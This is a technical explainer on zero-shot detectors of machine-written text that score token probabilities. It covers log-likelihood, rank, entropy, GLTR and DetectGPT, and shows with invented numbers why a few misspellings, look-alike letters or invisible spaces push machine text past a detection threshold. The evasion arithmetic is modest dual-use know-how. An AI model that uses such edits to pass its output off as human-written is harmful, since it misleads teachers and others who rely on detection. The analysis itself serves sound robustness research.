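# Why a few local edits mislead zero-shot AI-text detectors based on token probabilities

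## How token probabilities become a verdict

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. One approach, watermarking, adds a statistical signature while the model generates the text, so it requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Another trains a classifier on labelled human and machine texts. A zero-shot detector needs no labelled texts. It runs the passage through a language model, looks up how probable each word is under that model, combines the probabilities into one number and compares that number with a cut-off. Many papers call such detectors "metric-based".

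Zero-shot detectors need no training data and work on many kinds of text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that trained detectors did well on English news, much worse on English scientific writing and failed altogether on German, while zero-shot methods kept working. However, a few misspelled or swapped words in a machine-written text can lower its probabilities enough that it scores as more human than human writing. Such small edits have a large effect mostly because of the arithmetic that turns the probabilities of single tokens into a score.

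"Zero-shot" has recently also come to mean asking a large model who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one human text out of 9,687. What follows does not apply to that method, because it doesn't put a threshold on token probabilities.

### One sentence, scored by hand

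A token is the unit a language model reads and predicts, either a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates text by using these probabilities to pick a token, appending it and repeating. A detector runs the same model, called the scoring model in this role, over a finished text and looks up the probability it assigned to each token in the text.

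This example uses the sentence "The soup was too hot to eat" and treats each word as one token. "The" serves only as context, since nothing comes before it. The probabilities, ranks and entropies are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability | Log probability | Rank | Log-rank | Entropy at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.002 | −6.21 | 70 | 4.25 | 7.0 |
| was | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
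| too | 0.10 | −2.30 | 2 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| hot | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| to | 0.40 | −0.92 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| eat | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| *Average* | 0.26 | −2.12 | 12.7 | 0.82 | 3.3 |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole continuation, about three in a million. Such products shrink towards zero as a text grows, so detectors instead add the logarithms of the probabilities and divide by the number of tokens. The result, here −2.12, is the log-likelihood score. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this score, here about 8.3, and is higher for less predictable text. A perplexity of 8.3 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among about eight tokens.

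A token's rank is its place in the scoring model's list of predictions, where 1 is the most probable. "Soup" ranks 70th because many nouns can follow "The". "Soup" alone accounts for almost half of the sentence's total log probability and nearly all of its total rank.

Entropy measures how spread out the scoring model's prediction is, so unlike the other statistics, it doesn't depend on which token actually appears at that position. Suppose that after "The soup was too hot to" the model gives probability to only four continuations: "eat" at 0.5, "drink" at 0.25, and "touch" and "serve" at 0.125 each. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the four, or 1.21. If "serve" replaces "eat" in the text, the log probability at that position falls from −0.69 to −2.08, but the entropy stays at 1.21.

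### GLTR, a tool for readers

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), the early use of these quantities that later papers keep citing, left the verdict to a person. Its visual tool, the Giant Language model Test Room, measures the probability of the word that appears at each position in a text, the word's rank, and the entropy of the prediction. Probability and rank show whether the word was among the scoring model's top predictions. Entropy shows whether the preceding context is so familiar to the model that its next prediction is overly confident.

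The tool colours each word by rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. In the soup sentence, "soup" would be yellow and the other five scored words green. A page of machine text tends to be green and yellow, while human text has more red and purple.

To check this, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine texts were two sets of samples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and sports and election reports from the *Washington Post*'s Heliograf system. The human texts came from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. When GPT-2 scored the texts, words outside its top 100 predictions appeared 2.41 times as often in the human texts as in the machine texts. With BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, the ratio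 was 1.67.

They also trained a simple statistical classifier on the measurements from four of the sources and tested it on the other two. Using the share of words in each of the four colour buckets, it separated human from machine text with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC, explained below) of 0.87, compared with 0.71 using the average word probability. The second figure has an uncertainty of ±0.25, so the exact gap means little. Because the classifier learned from labelled texts, it is not strictly a zero-shot detector.

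Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing judged five texts without the colours and then, after a short tutorial, five with them. Their accuracy rose from 54.2%, barely above chance, to 72.3%. Because the coloured round always came second, some of the 18-point gain may be due to practice or the tutorial rather than the colours.

### The three basic scores, and why machine text does well on them

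Later detectors dropped the reader and kept the averages. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, write $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for the scoring model's probability of token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, and $r(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for its rank. As in the soup sentence, scoring starts at the second token:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

$$\text{rank} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(x_i\mid x_{<i}) \qquad \text{log-rank} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\log r(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

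A higher log-likelihood score, or a lower rank or log-rank, suggests that a machine wrote the text. Log-rank is less sensitive to outliers than rank, because a token ranked 10,000th adds 10,000 to a sum of ranks but only 9.2 to a sum of log-ranks.

Why should machine text score well? Suppose first that the scoring model also generated the text. At each position it picked token $v$ with probability $p(v)$, so probable tokens turn up often simply because they are probable. The log probability to expect is $\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is minus the entropy, $-H(p)$. A human writer chooses with other tendencies; call that distribution $h$. The expected log probability of the human's token under the same scoring model is

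$$\sum_v h(v)\log p(v) = -H(h) - D(h\,\|\,p),$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ and is never negative. If the human's choices are at least as varied as the model's, the human text must score lower, by $D$ or more.

That condition can fail. Under the formula, a writer with narrow habits can score higher than the model's own samples, and someone who always chose the model's most probable token would easily do so. The formula also covers text from another language model if that model's distribution replaces $h$. In that case, the machine text is not guaranteed to score higher than the human text.

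The way programs pick tokens usually widens the gap, because few draw from the full list. A low "temperature" sharpens the probabilities before the draw, top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Gehrmann and colleagues explicitly assumed that generators draw from the head of the distribution. Mitchell and colleagues measured the effect on news text, where the log-likelihood score's AUROC rose from 0.83 with the full list to 0.87 with the top 40 tokens and 0.92 with top-*p* at 0.96. A repetition penalty narrows the gap by making tokens less likely once they have appeared. Using *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million texts, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the penalty cut detectors' accuracy by up to 38 points.

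In the same benchmark, the pattern holds for ChatGPT but not for MPT, an open model. Scored by LLaMA 7B, human texts had a mean perplexity of 9.09, compared with 3.39 for ChatGPT's texts and 14.0 for MPT's. A detector that used perplexity alone would therefore tend to rate MPT's texts as more human than those written by people.

Entropy has been the least dependable of these measures, and researchers disagree on whether low or high entropy indicates machine text. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to have low entropy, and He, Shen and colleagues (2023) repeat that rule in *MGTBench*, another benchmark. Mitchell and colleagues more often found the reverse, so they treated high entropy as the sign of machine text.

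The robustness literature uses the name "GLTR" for several different methods. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a stress test of detectors, uses it for a plain average of next-token probabilities, which is close to the log-likelihood score but very different from the coloured tool. For He and colleagues, it means the shares of words in the rank buckets, and for Dugan and colleagues, a version that bins tokens with a cut-off at rank 10. So a finding that "GLTR" collapses under some edit may concern any of these methods, and it usually doesn't concern the original tool, in which a person reads the colours. "Average probability" is also ambiguous, because it can mean an average of probabilities or of their logarithms. In the soup sentence those are 0.26 and −2.12, and a single very improbable token moves the average of logarithms far more.

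### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

A score becomes a verdict when someone picks a threshold. If higher scores mean more machine-like text, the detector flags every text at or above the threshold. There is no natural threshold, and guesses can give very different results. In a table from *RAID*, reproduced in *Who Writes What* (2025), the benchmark's version of GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. Dugan and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of human texts, then measure the share of machine texts it catches. This share is the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. Even a 5% false positive rate is high when a flag can lead to a misconduct hearing for a student.

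AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human text. Say three machine texts score −1.9, −2.2 and −2.6, and three human texts score −2.4, −2.9 and −3.1. The machine text has the higher, more machine-like score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, human texts tend to get more machine-like scores than machine texts do.

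AUROC and the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate can rank the same detectors in opposite order. On unedited news text, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for log-rank and 0.92 for a classifier they trained. At a 5% false positive rate, however, log-rank caught 50% of machine texts and the classifier only 5.4%. At a 20% false positive rate, the classifier caught 99.6%. A few human texts with very machine-like scores are enough to cause this, because they barely change AUROC, which is an average over pairs of texts, but raise the threshold needed to keep false positives low. The true positive rate is therefore the first measure to check when choosing a detector for real use.

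### The scoring model, and what the scores are worth now

The early results look respectable. Mitchell and colleagues tested the basic scores as baselines for their own method, which compares a text with altered copies. They used five generators, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, and let each one score its own output. The AUROCs, averaged over the five:

| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
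|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Entropy (high = machine) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

These figures are dated and make detection look more reliable than it is. Even among them, the log-likelihood score on news falls from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.77 for GPT-NeoX. They also depend on the detector having token probabilities from the model that wrote the text. If the author is unknown, or is a commercial model that does not release its probabilities, the detector must use another model's probabilities instead.

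Scoring text with a substitute model instead of the one that generated it can weaken detection. In results from *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the log-likelihood score averaged an AUROC of 0.83 over twelve generators when each generator scored its own text, and 0.71 when GPT-J, an open model from 2021, scored it. The gap is approximate because the datasets and generators differ slightly between the two averages. There are exceptions, since GPT-J separated Llama 3's text from human text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. The choice of substitute also matters a good deal. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, scored the same Claude 3.5 Haiku passages with several models and got AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.73.

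Guo and colleagues again used GPT-J to test newer generators on scientific text. The log-likelihood score reached 0.73 for GPT-5, 0.78 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.75 for GLM-4.5-Flash, which is better than guessing but well short of usable.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported worse results. With Falcon-7B as the scoring model, the log-likelihood score reached 0.76, 0.56 and 0.43 on three benchmarks of unedited text, and at a 5% false positive rate it caught between 9% and 15% of machine texts. On the benchmark with the 0.43 result, text from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B usually scored as more machine-like than human text (0.78), while text from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B almost always scored as less machine-like (0.03). The generators in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are only a guess at how the score would perform on models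 from late 2026.

Token probabilities still hold plenty of evidence. Tang and colleagues reached 0.94 on that same benchmark with a different calculation on Falcon-7B's probabilities. The plain average of the probabilities fails, and a measurement by Guo and colleagues suggests why. They used GPT-J to score news text from Llama 3. Among the 15% least probable tokens of each passage, the machine's were on average 9.7 times as probable as the human's, compared with only 1.4 times among the other 85%. Most of a text is routine wording that people and models share, so human and machine texts differ largely in how improbable their least probable words are. A misspelling or an odd synonym adds a very improbable word to a machine text, which makes it look more like human writing.

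## Tracing what one changed word does to the score

A single edit affects the log-likelihood score in two ways. The scoring model gives the new token a low probability, and it predicts every later token from a context that contains the edit. The size of these two effects and the length of the text determine how many edits it takes to mislead a detector.

### The direct effect and the follow-on effects

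From here on, $n$ is the number of scored tokens. Suppose someone replaces token $x_i$ with $x'_i$ and leaves the rest of the text alone. The scoring model reads from left to right, so the tokens before position $i$ keep their log probabilities. The score changes by

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\underbrace{\log p(x'_i\mid x_{<i})-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}_{\text{direct effect}}+\sum_{j>i}\underbrace{\big(\log p(x_j\mid x'_{<j})-\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})\big)}_{\text{follow-on effect at token } j}\Big],$$

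where $x'_{<j}$ is the context with the replacement in it.

In the soup sentence, changing "hot" to "loud" lowers the probability of the word at that position from 0.25 to 0.00002 (these probabilities are again invented). Its log probability falls from −1.39 to −10.82, a direct effect of −9.43. "To" is nearly as likely after "too loud" as after "too hot", so its log probability falls by only 0.13. The probability of "eat" drops from 0.50 to 0.15, which lowers its log probability by 1.20. The total change is −10.77. Averaged over six tokens, this lowers the score from −2.12 to −3.91 and raises the perplexity from 8.3 to 50.

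Changing a word can also raise the probability of later words. If "soup" replaces "meal" a few words before "spoon", "spoon" becomes easier to predict. A synonym sometimes has this effect, but a misspelling rarely does.

The bracket in the formula equals the log probability of the whole edited text minus that of the original. Anyone testing a detector can get the total effect of an edit by scoring both versions and subtracting the totals. Separating the direct effect from the follow-on effects requires the log probabilities of the individual tokens.

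### When one word becomes several tokens

The formula assumes that one token replaces another, but a misspelling usually replaces one token with several. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) explains that the common byte-pair method builds a tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of bytes in its training text. Common words occur often enough to get their own tokens, but most of their misspellings are too rare. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), adding one typo to single-token words split them into two to five tokens. "Development" without its "p", for example, became "de", "vel" and "oment". Look-alike characters have a similar effect because they turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones (Creanga and Dinu, 2026, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*).

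*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those that keep whole words as tokens tend to be more vulnerable to character-level noise, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces divide the word more consistently.

Splitting also makes the text longer, and that softens the blow. Let the original word have log probability $a$, let its $k$ new pieces have log probabilities that sum to $b$, let $F$ be the sum of the follow-on effects, and let $L$ be the original score. Then

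$$\Delta=\frac{(b-a)+F-(k-1)L}{n+k-1}.$$

Because $L$ is negative, the last term in the numerator raises the score. Each extra token therefore lowers the average only to the extent that its log probability is below that average. Suppose "development" had a log probability of −1.5 and the three pieces that replace it have −7.0, −3.5 and −4.0, for a total of −14.5, which is 13 lower. In a 120-token text with a score of −2.0, a loss of 13 spread over the old length would lower the score by 0.108. With two more tokens in the count, the score falls by only 0.074, equivalent to a loss of 9 spread over 122 tokens. A piece that the model predicts almost perfectly, say at −0.1, even raises the average a little.

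Edits throughout a document can add a great many tokens. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) measured this in *NormDetect* on texts from the RAID benchmark. Documents with look-alike letters averaged 489 tokens, against 327 after cleaning, and documents with invisible zero-width spaces averaged 506, against 279. The spaces added proportionally more tokens but shifted the score from the Binoculars detector less. Binoculars divides a text's surprise by the surprise that a pair of models would expect. Its mean ratio rose from 0.80 on unedited machine text to 0.85 with the spaces and 0.93 with the look-alike letters. The division makes this indirect evidence, but it fits the formula, in which the number of extra tokens matters less than how improbable they are.

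Splitting also makes these effects harder to measure, because the tokens of the two versions no longer line up. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how GPT-2 responds to altered input, notes that its results for typos, character changes, word changes and synonyms mix the effect of the change itself with those of retokenization and shifted positions. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) uses a control that would help here too. The tokenizer encodes "young" as one token and the typo "youneg" as "you" and "neg", so the comparison text contains the correct word forced into two tokens, "y" and "oung". Because the token counts match, any remaining difference comes from the misspelling.

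### Three edits in a text of 120 tokens

The numbers in this example are invented. A text has 120 tokens. Machine texts average a log probability of −2.0 per token, human texts average −2.5, and the detector flags any text at or above the midpoint, −2.25. Each edit keeps the token count the same and lowers the total log probability by 10 at the changed token and by 3 across later tokens. A drop of 10 means that the new token is about 22,000 times less probable than the old one, which is plausible for a word that makes no sense in its place.

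One edit lowers the score by 13/120, or 0.108. The table shows how the score of an average machine text changes over five edits, then does the same for a text ten times as long.

| Edits | Score, 120 tokens | Perplexity | Score, 1,200 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.000 | 7.39 | −2.000 | 7.39 |
| 1 | −2.108 | 8.23 | −2.011 | 7.47 |
| 2 | −2.217 | 9.18 | −2.022 | 7.55 |
| 3 | −2.325 | 10.23 | −2.033 | 7.63 |
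| 4 | −2.433 | 11.40 | −2.043 | 7.72 |
| 5 | −2.542 | 12.70 | −2.054 | 7.80 |

The threshold is a perplexity of 9.49, and the human average is 12.18. The short text passes the threshold at the third edit and the human average at the fifth, though its other 115 tokens are still machine-generated. Five edits barely change the perplexity of the long text, which passes the threshold after 24 edits and the human average after 47.

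If $g$ is the distance from the text's score to the threshold and $c$ is the cost of one edit, the number of edits needed is about

$$k\approx\frac{n\,g}{c}.$$

For the short text this gives 120 × 0.25 / 13, or 2.3, which rounds up to three tokens. The share of tokens that must change, $g/c$, doesn't depend on length, and here it is about 2% to reach the threshold and 4% to reach the human average. Greater length therefore protects well against a handful of typos but not against typos that occur at a steady rate.

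The gap between machine and human text can be smaller or larger than 0.5. Creanga and Dinu measured mean GPT-2 perplexities of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text on 200 samples, mostly from older generators. Taking logarithms gives a gap of about 0.28, which is approximate because the logarithm of a mean perplexity isn't quite the mean score. At 13 per edit, a 120-token text would need two edits to get halfway and three to close the gap. RAID's perplexities for ChatGPT and human text give a gap of about 1.0, which would take five edits to get halfway and ten to close, while MPT's text needs none. The number of edits a detector can withstand depends heavily on which model generated the text, so a test on one generator is weak evidence about another.

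Edits also differ in how much they change the score, but the rule treats them all the same. Two edits close together affect the probabilities of some of the same later tokens, so their effects on those tokens may not simply add up. After several misspellings, the model may also assign a higher probability to the next one, in which case later edits would change the score less than the first.

### How far the follow-on effects reach

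The figure of 3 for the follow-on effect is the least certain number in the example. Many researchers have altered a model's context and measured the effect on its later predictions, but they usually altered long stretches or removed the context entirely. Their results are better evidence of how far the effect reaches than of how large it is when one word changes.

The early work used LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) shuffled, dropped and replaced words at varying distances from the word the model had to predict. Shuffling a 20-token stretch hardly mattered once it lay more than 20 tokens back, and shuffling everything beyond 50 tokens had no effect. Replacing those distant words with random text still made predictions somewhat worse, so the model was using which words had occurred even at distances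 where it no longer used their order. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports much the same for transformers. When the first 256 tokens of a passage were shuffled, the likelihood of later tokens had almost recovered 50 tokens after the shuffled part.

More recent measurements show that the influence of earlier text declines gradually with distance, with no sharp boundary. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-J increasing amounts of preceding text and recorded how much each added token changed the prediction. The change shrank roughly in proportion to distance. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, found a similar curve with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on ten collections of writing and speech. The benefit of context in its proper order over the same words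 scrambled fell approximately as 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance in tokens, out to about 1,000 tokens. In log probabilities, the units that matter here, the decline was slightly steeper, with an exponent of 1.18.

If the harm from a single edit follows that curve, the example needs only a small correction. When an edit in the middle of the 120-token text does a total harm of 3 to later tokens, about 70% of it falls on the next ten. The same edit in the middle of the 1,200-token text has ten times as many tokens after it, and the total harm to them is about 3.8. The long text would then cross the threshold after 22 edits instead of 24. This is an extrapolation, because Barenholtz measured the value of ordered context and fitted the curve only at distances of ten tokens or more, while most of the harm in this calculation falls on closer tokens.

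The kind of word matters as well. Khandelwal and colleagues found that dropping all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, while dropping as many words at random raised it by 17%. Cífka and Liutkus found that proper nouns were the most informative context. A name often appears again, and a model predicts the repeat partly by copying. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) shows that removing a word's distant earlier occurrences made the word harder to predict only when it had not also occurred within the previous 2,000 tokens. So a misspelled name may make later words harder to predict than a misspelled adverb would, but another correct mention nearby should offset much of the effect.

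Other evidence suggests that a few changed tokens have little effect on later predictions. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts that differed in a small share of their tokens. With 5% changed, nearly all the models still produced the same next token, and they were most sensitive to changes near the end of the prompt. However, the most probable token can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the log-likelihood score by 0.59. The experiment would therefore miss most of the changes in later tokens' probabilities that a detector adds up.

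For a clearly misplaced or misspelled word, the direct effect probably makes up most of the change in the score, and most of the rest comes from words in the same sentence or the next. None of these studies compared the two parts for a single edit to a finished text.

### Why an average of logarithms is fragile

Corrupting a single value can move an average as far as you like, whereas moving a median that far requires corrupting half the data. Statisticians describe this with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate without limit.

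A log probability can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit, so a single unlikely token can have an extreme value. The log probability is −13.8 for a one-in-a-million token and −20.7 for a one-in-a-billion token. In a text that averages −2.0 per token, making an average token perfectly predictable raises the total by only 2, so it would take six or seven such changes to offset one edit that lowers a token's log probability by 13. The logarithm also magnifies differences between small probabilities. A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers the log probability by 0.02, whereas an equal fall from 0.0101 to 0.0001 lowers it by 4.6.

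Unedited texts have this problem too. In *kNNProxy*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) found extremely low values in both human and GPT-4 text when an older model scored the text, and noted that these values can dominate the average.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, prove a version of the counting rule for very long texts. In their model an adversary controls a fixed share of the tokens. Leaving out some correction terms, a plain average can fail once that share exceeds

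$$\frac{\text{machine average}-\text{human average}}{\text{machine average}-\text{lowest possible token score}}.$$

A detector fails here if any threshold strict enough to drive false positives to zero also misses nearly every machine text under the worst contamination. With a machine average of −2.0, a human average of −2.5, and a lowest token score of −12, the limit is 0.5/10, or 5%. This is $g/c$ again, but with the gap measured to the human average, because scores in long texts cluster tightly around their averages and the threshold can sit just above the human one.

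The theorem leaves out most of an edit's effect on later tokens because it assumes the contamination happens during writing, so the machine chooses those tokens to suit the altered context. When someone edits a finished text, the later tokens were chosen to suit the original word. Including this effect, which is 3 in the example, lowers the limit from 5% to 3.8%.

Li and colleagues also work out when detection becomes impossible for any method. The limit depends on the ratio between the probability the machine gives a token and the probability the most similar human source gives it. If this ratio never exceeds two, an adversary must control half of the tokens to make machine and human text indistinguishable. A detector that averages token scores can therefore fail while most of the evidence is still in the text.

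Other ways of combining the same predictions limit the effect of one changed word to different degrees. Suppose one of 120 tokens falls from a probability of 0.3 and rank 1 to a probability near zero and rank 20,000 out of a vocabulary of 128,000. The direct effects are as follows.

| Score | Change from this edit | Largest possible change from one token |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 167 | 1,067 |
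| Log-likelihood | 0.083 | no fixed limit |
| Average log-rank | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Average probability | 0.0025 | 0.0083 |
| Share of words in a GLTR colour bucket | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |

Raw rank is affected most. When Li and colleagues replaced a fifth of each machine-generated text with human passages at random places, the share of these texts that raw rank detected at a 5% false positive rate fell from 71% to 0.1%. The share that log-rank detected fell from 67% to 12%.

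Log-rank has a cap because no token can rank lower than the size of the vocabulary, but the cap is too high to help much. Zychlinski and Kainan list vocabularies from about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.2 to 262,000 for Gemma 3, which puts the largest possible log-rank between 11.8 and 12.5. An ordinary bad edit changes the score by nearly that much, so edits should distort log-rank and log-likelihood about equally.

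Average probability and the bucket shares are much steadier, because one token can move them by at most 1/*n*. Follow-on effects add to this when they push other tokens into a different bucket. Whether the movement matters depends on the gap between human and machine text. Suppose words outside the top 100 predictions make up 4% of a machine text and, by the GLTR experiment's ratio of 2.41, 9.6% of a human one. In 120 tokens, that is a difference of about seven words, so seven edits close the gap, hardly more than the five needed for the log-likelihood score. If the machine text's share is 10%, closing the gap takes 17 edits.

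Average probability can tolerate more edits, but it is a weak detector even on unedited text. In an invented example where machine text averages 0.40, human text averages 0.33, and each edit removes a probability of 0.40, it takes 21 edits to close the gap.

Wang and colleagues describe their "GLTR" as an average of next-token probabilities, but it probably averages logarithms. They report that two to six character edits in texts of about 120 tokens made most of the detectors they tested worse than chance, yet six edits can directly lower an average of plain probabilities by at most 0.05.

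Giving the least probable tokens less weight would reduce the effect of an edit, but it would also discount much of the evidence, which those tokens carry. When Guo and colleagues averaged only the low-probability tokens in unedited text, AUROC rose by an average of 25 points for the log-likelihood score and 19 for log-rank. But an edit can shift such a score more, because the score averages fewer tokens. If it averages the 18 least probable tokens out of 120, and an edit puts a token at −12 among them in place of one at −4, the average falls by 0.44, about five times the direct effect on the full average. The gap between human and machine text is also wider with this score, so it may or may not be more fragile overall.

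### Why more edits reverse the order

Edits can lower a detector's AUROC almost to 0, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, because nearly all of them shift the score in the same direction and only the machine texts are edited. If the edits acted like noise, they would blur the two groups of texts together, and the AUROC would fall no lower than 0.5.

The table extends the 120-token example by assuming that human and machine scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that every machine text receives the same number of edits. The last column uses a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

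| Edits per machine text | Average machine score | AUROC | Machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 1 | −2.11 | 0.87 | 47% |
| 3 | −2.33 | 0.69 | 17% |
| 5 | −2.54 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 10 | −3.08 | 0.05 | 0% |

At five edits, the two groups' scores almost coincide and the detector is close to guessing. With more edits, nearly all the machine texts look more human than the human texts. If each of ten edits had been equally likely to raise or lower the total by 13, the machine scores would have spread out around the same average, and the AUROC would still be 0.85. But log probabilities can't exceed zero, which leaves no room for such gains, so the edits' effects don't cancel.

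Wang and colleagues observed this sequence in real scores. As edits increased, the human and machine curves first overlapped and then changed places, with AUROCs near 0 for the simplest scores. Real edits also change the score by different amounts, so they widen the machine curve as well as shift it. *T-Detect* (2025) describes the resulting distribution as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are more common than a bell curve predicts, which makes detectors that assume a bell curve less reliable.

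The last column of the table falls sooner than the AUROC. Under these assumptions, the halfway threshold of −2.25 flags 16% of human texts. Reducing that to 5% means raising the threshold to −2.09, which is so close to the machine average that a single edit takes the average machine text below it. A detector that looks robust to edits at a lenient threshold may therefore not be robust at the stricter one a university would use to protect human writers.

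An AUROC near 0 means that the score still separates the two groups, but in reverse order. A detector that also flagged very low scores would catch about three quarters of the machine texts with ten edits. It would miss nearly all of those with five, because their scores are in the middle of the human range. It would also flag another 5% of human texts, the ones with the most typos, unusual names or rare words.

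The reversal depends on the edits reaching only one group. Human texts contain misspellings too, and if both groups had them at the same rate and each misspelling lowered the score by the same amount, both averages would fall equally and their order would not change. Robustness tests usually edit only the machine texts, which is a fair model of someone trying to avoid detection but a poor model of ordinary typing errors, because those affect everyone.

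## Scores that compare the text with altered copies

The basic scores depend only on a text's own log probability, so a few improbable words can push a machine-written text below the human average. Mitchell and colleagues' DetectGPT instead measures how far the log probability falls when a second model rewords small parts of the text. A misspelled word lowers the log probability of the original, but also of every reworded copy that still contains it. Subtracting the copies' average from the original's value therefore removes most of the misspelling's effect.

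### How DetectGPT works

The code that Mitchell and colleagues published works as follows.

1. It splits the text at spaces and masks random spans of two words, leaving at least one word between spans. In a text of 120 words it masks nine spans, which is 18 words or 15%.
2. T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, writes new words for each gap. It samples them at random, so repeating the process gives a different copy each time, and a refill can be longer or shorter than the two words it replaces.
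3. The scoring model computes the log-likelihood score of the original and of every perturbed copy. The main experiments used up to 100 copies per text.
4. The code subtracts the copies' mean score from the original's.
5. In the normalised version, it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores.

Writing $\ell$ for the log-likelihood score and $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_K$ for the copies, the two versions are

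$$d(x)=\ell(x)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\tilde x_k),\qquad z(x)=\frac{d(x)}{\text{standard deviation of the }\ell(\tilde x_k)}.$$

A high value of either score suggests that a machine wrote the text. With only one altered copy, there is no spread to divide by, so the code divides by 1.

The code sets the masking rate to 0.3 but masks only about 15% of the words, because its formula for the number of spans also counts a one-word margin on each side of every span. The code also masks whole words, regardless of how the scoring model tokenizes them. If a masked misspelling consists of three tokens, T5 replaces all three at once.

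### The curvature argument

A program that generates text mostly picks probable words, so the log probability of its output should be near a local maximum among similar texts, and most small rewordings should lower it. People choose words for other reasons, so some rewordings of a human text raise its log probability and others lower it, and the average change should be smaller.

The mathematical version treats the text as a point $x$ in a continuous space, the log probability as a smooth function $f$, and each refill as a small random step $u$. If the steps average to zero and have unit variance in every direction, with no correlation between directions, a second-order expansion gives

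$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(x+u)\;\approx\;-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top H u\big]\;=\;-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $x$. The slope terms cancel because the steps go in all directions equally. What is left is the curvature, which is strongly negative at a sharp peak, so the difference is large and positive there. Real text is not continuous, so this is a motivation rather than a proof.

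The argument depends on the copies staying fluent. If T5 filled the gaps with nonsense, the log probability would fall sharply for human and machine text alike. Suppose each random word lowered it by 10. Replacing 18 words would then lower any text's total by about 180, and the noise in that figure could easily hide a difference of about 20 between human and machine text.

Experiments with weaker refill models support this. In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) averaged DetectGPT's AUROC over six generators and three kinds of text. With 100 copies, the average was 0.92 using refills from T5-3B and 0.85 using refills from the smaller T5-large. With ten copies from T5-3B it was 0.87, so better refills improved detection more than a tenfold increase in copies did.

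Researchers disagree slightly on how altering human text affects its score. Wang and colleagues describe the altered copies as scoring about the same as the original, while Su and colleagues expect altered copies of both human and machine text to score worse, with a larger drop for machine text. A threshold can work in either case, but if the score for human text also drops, an edit has a smaller gap to close.

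### Results on unedited text

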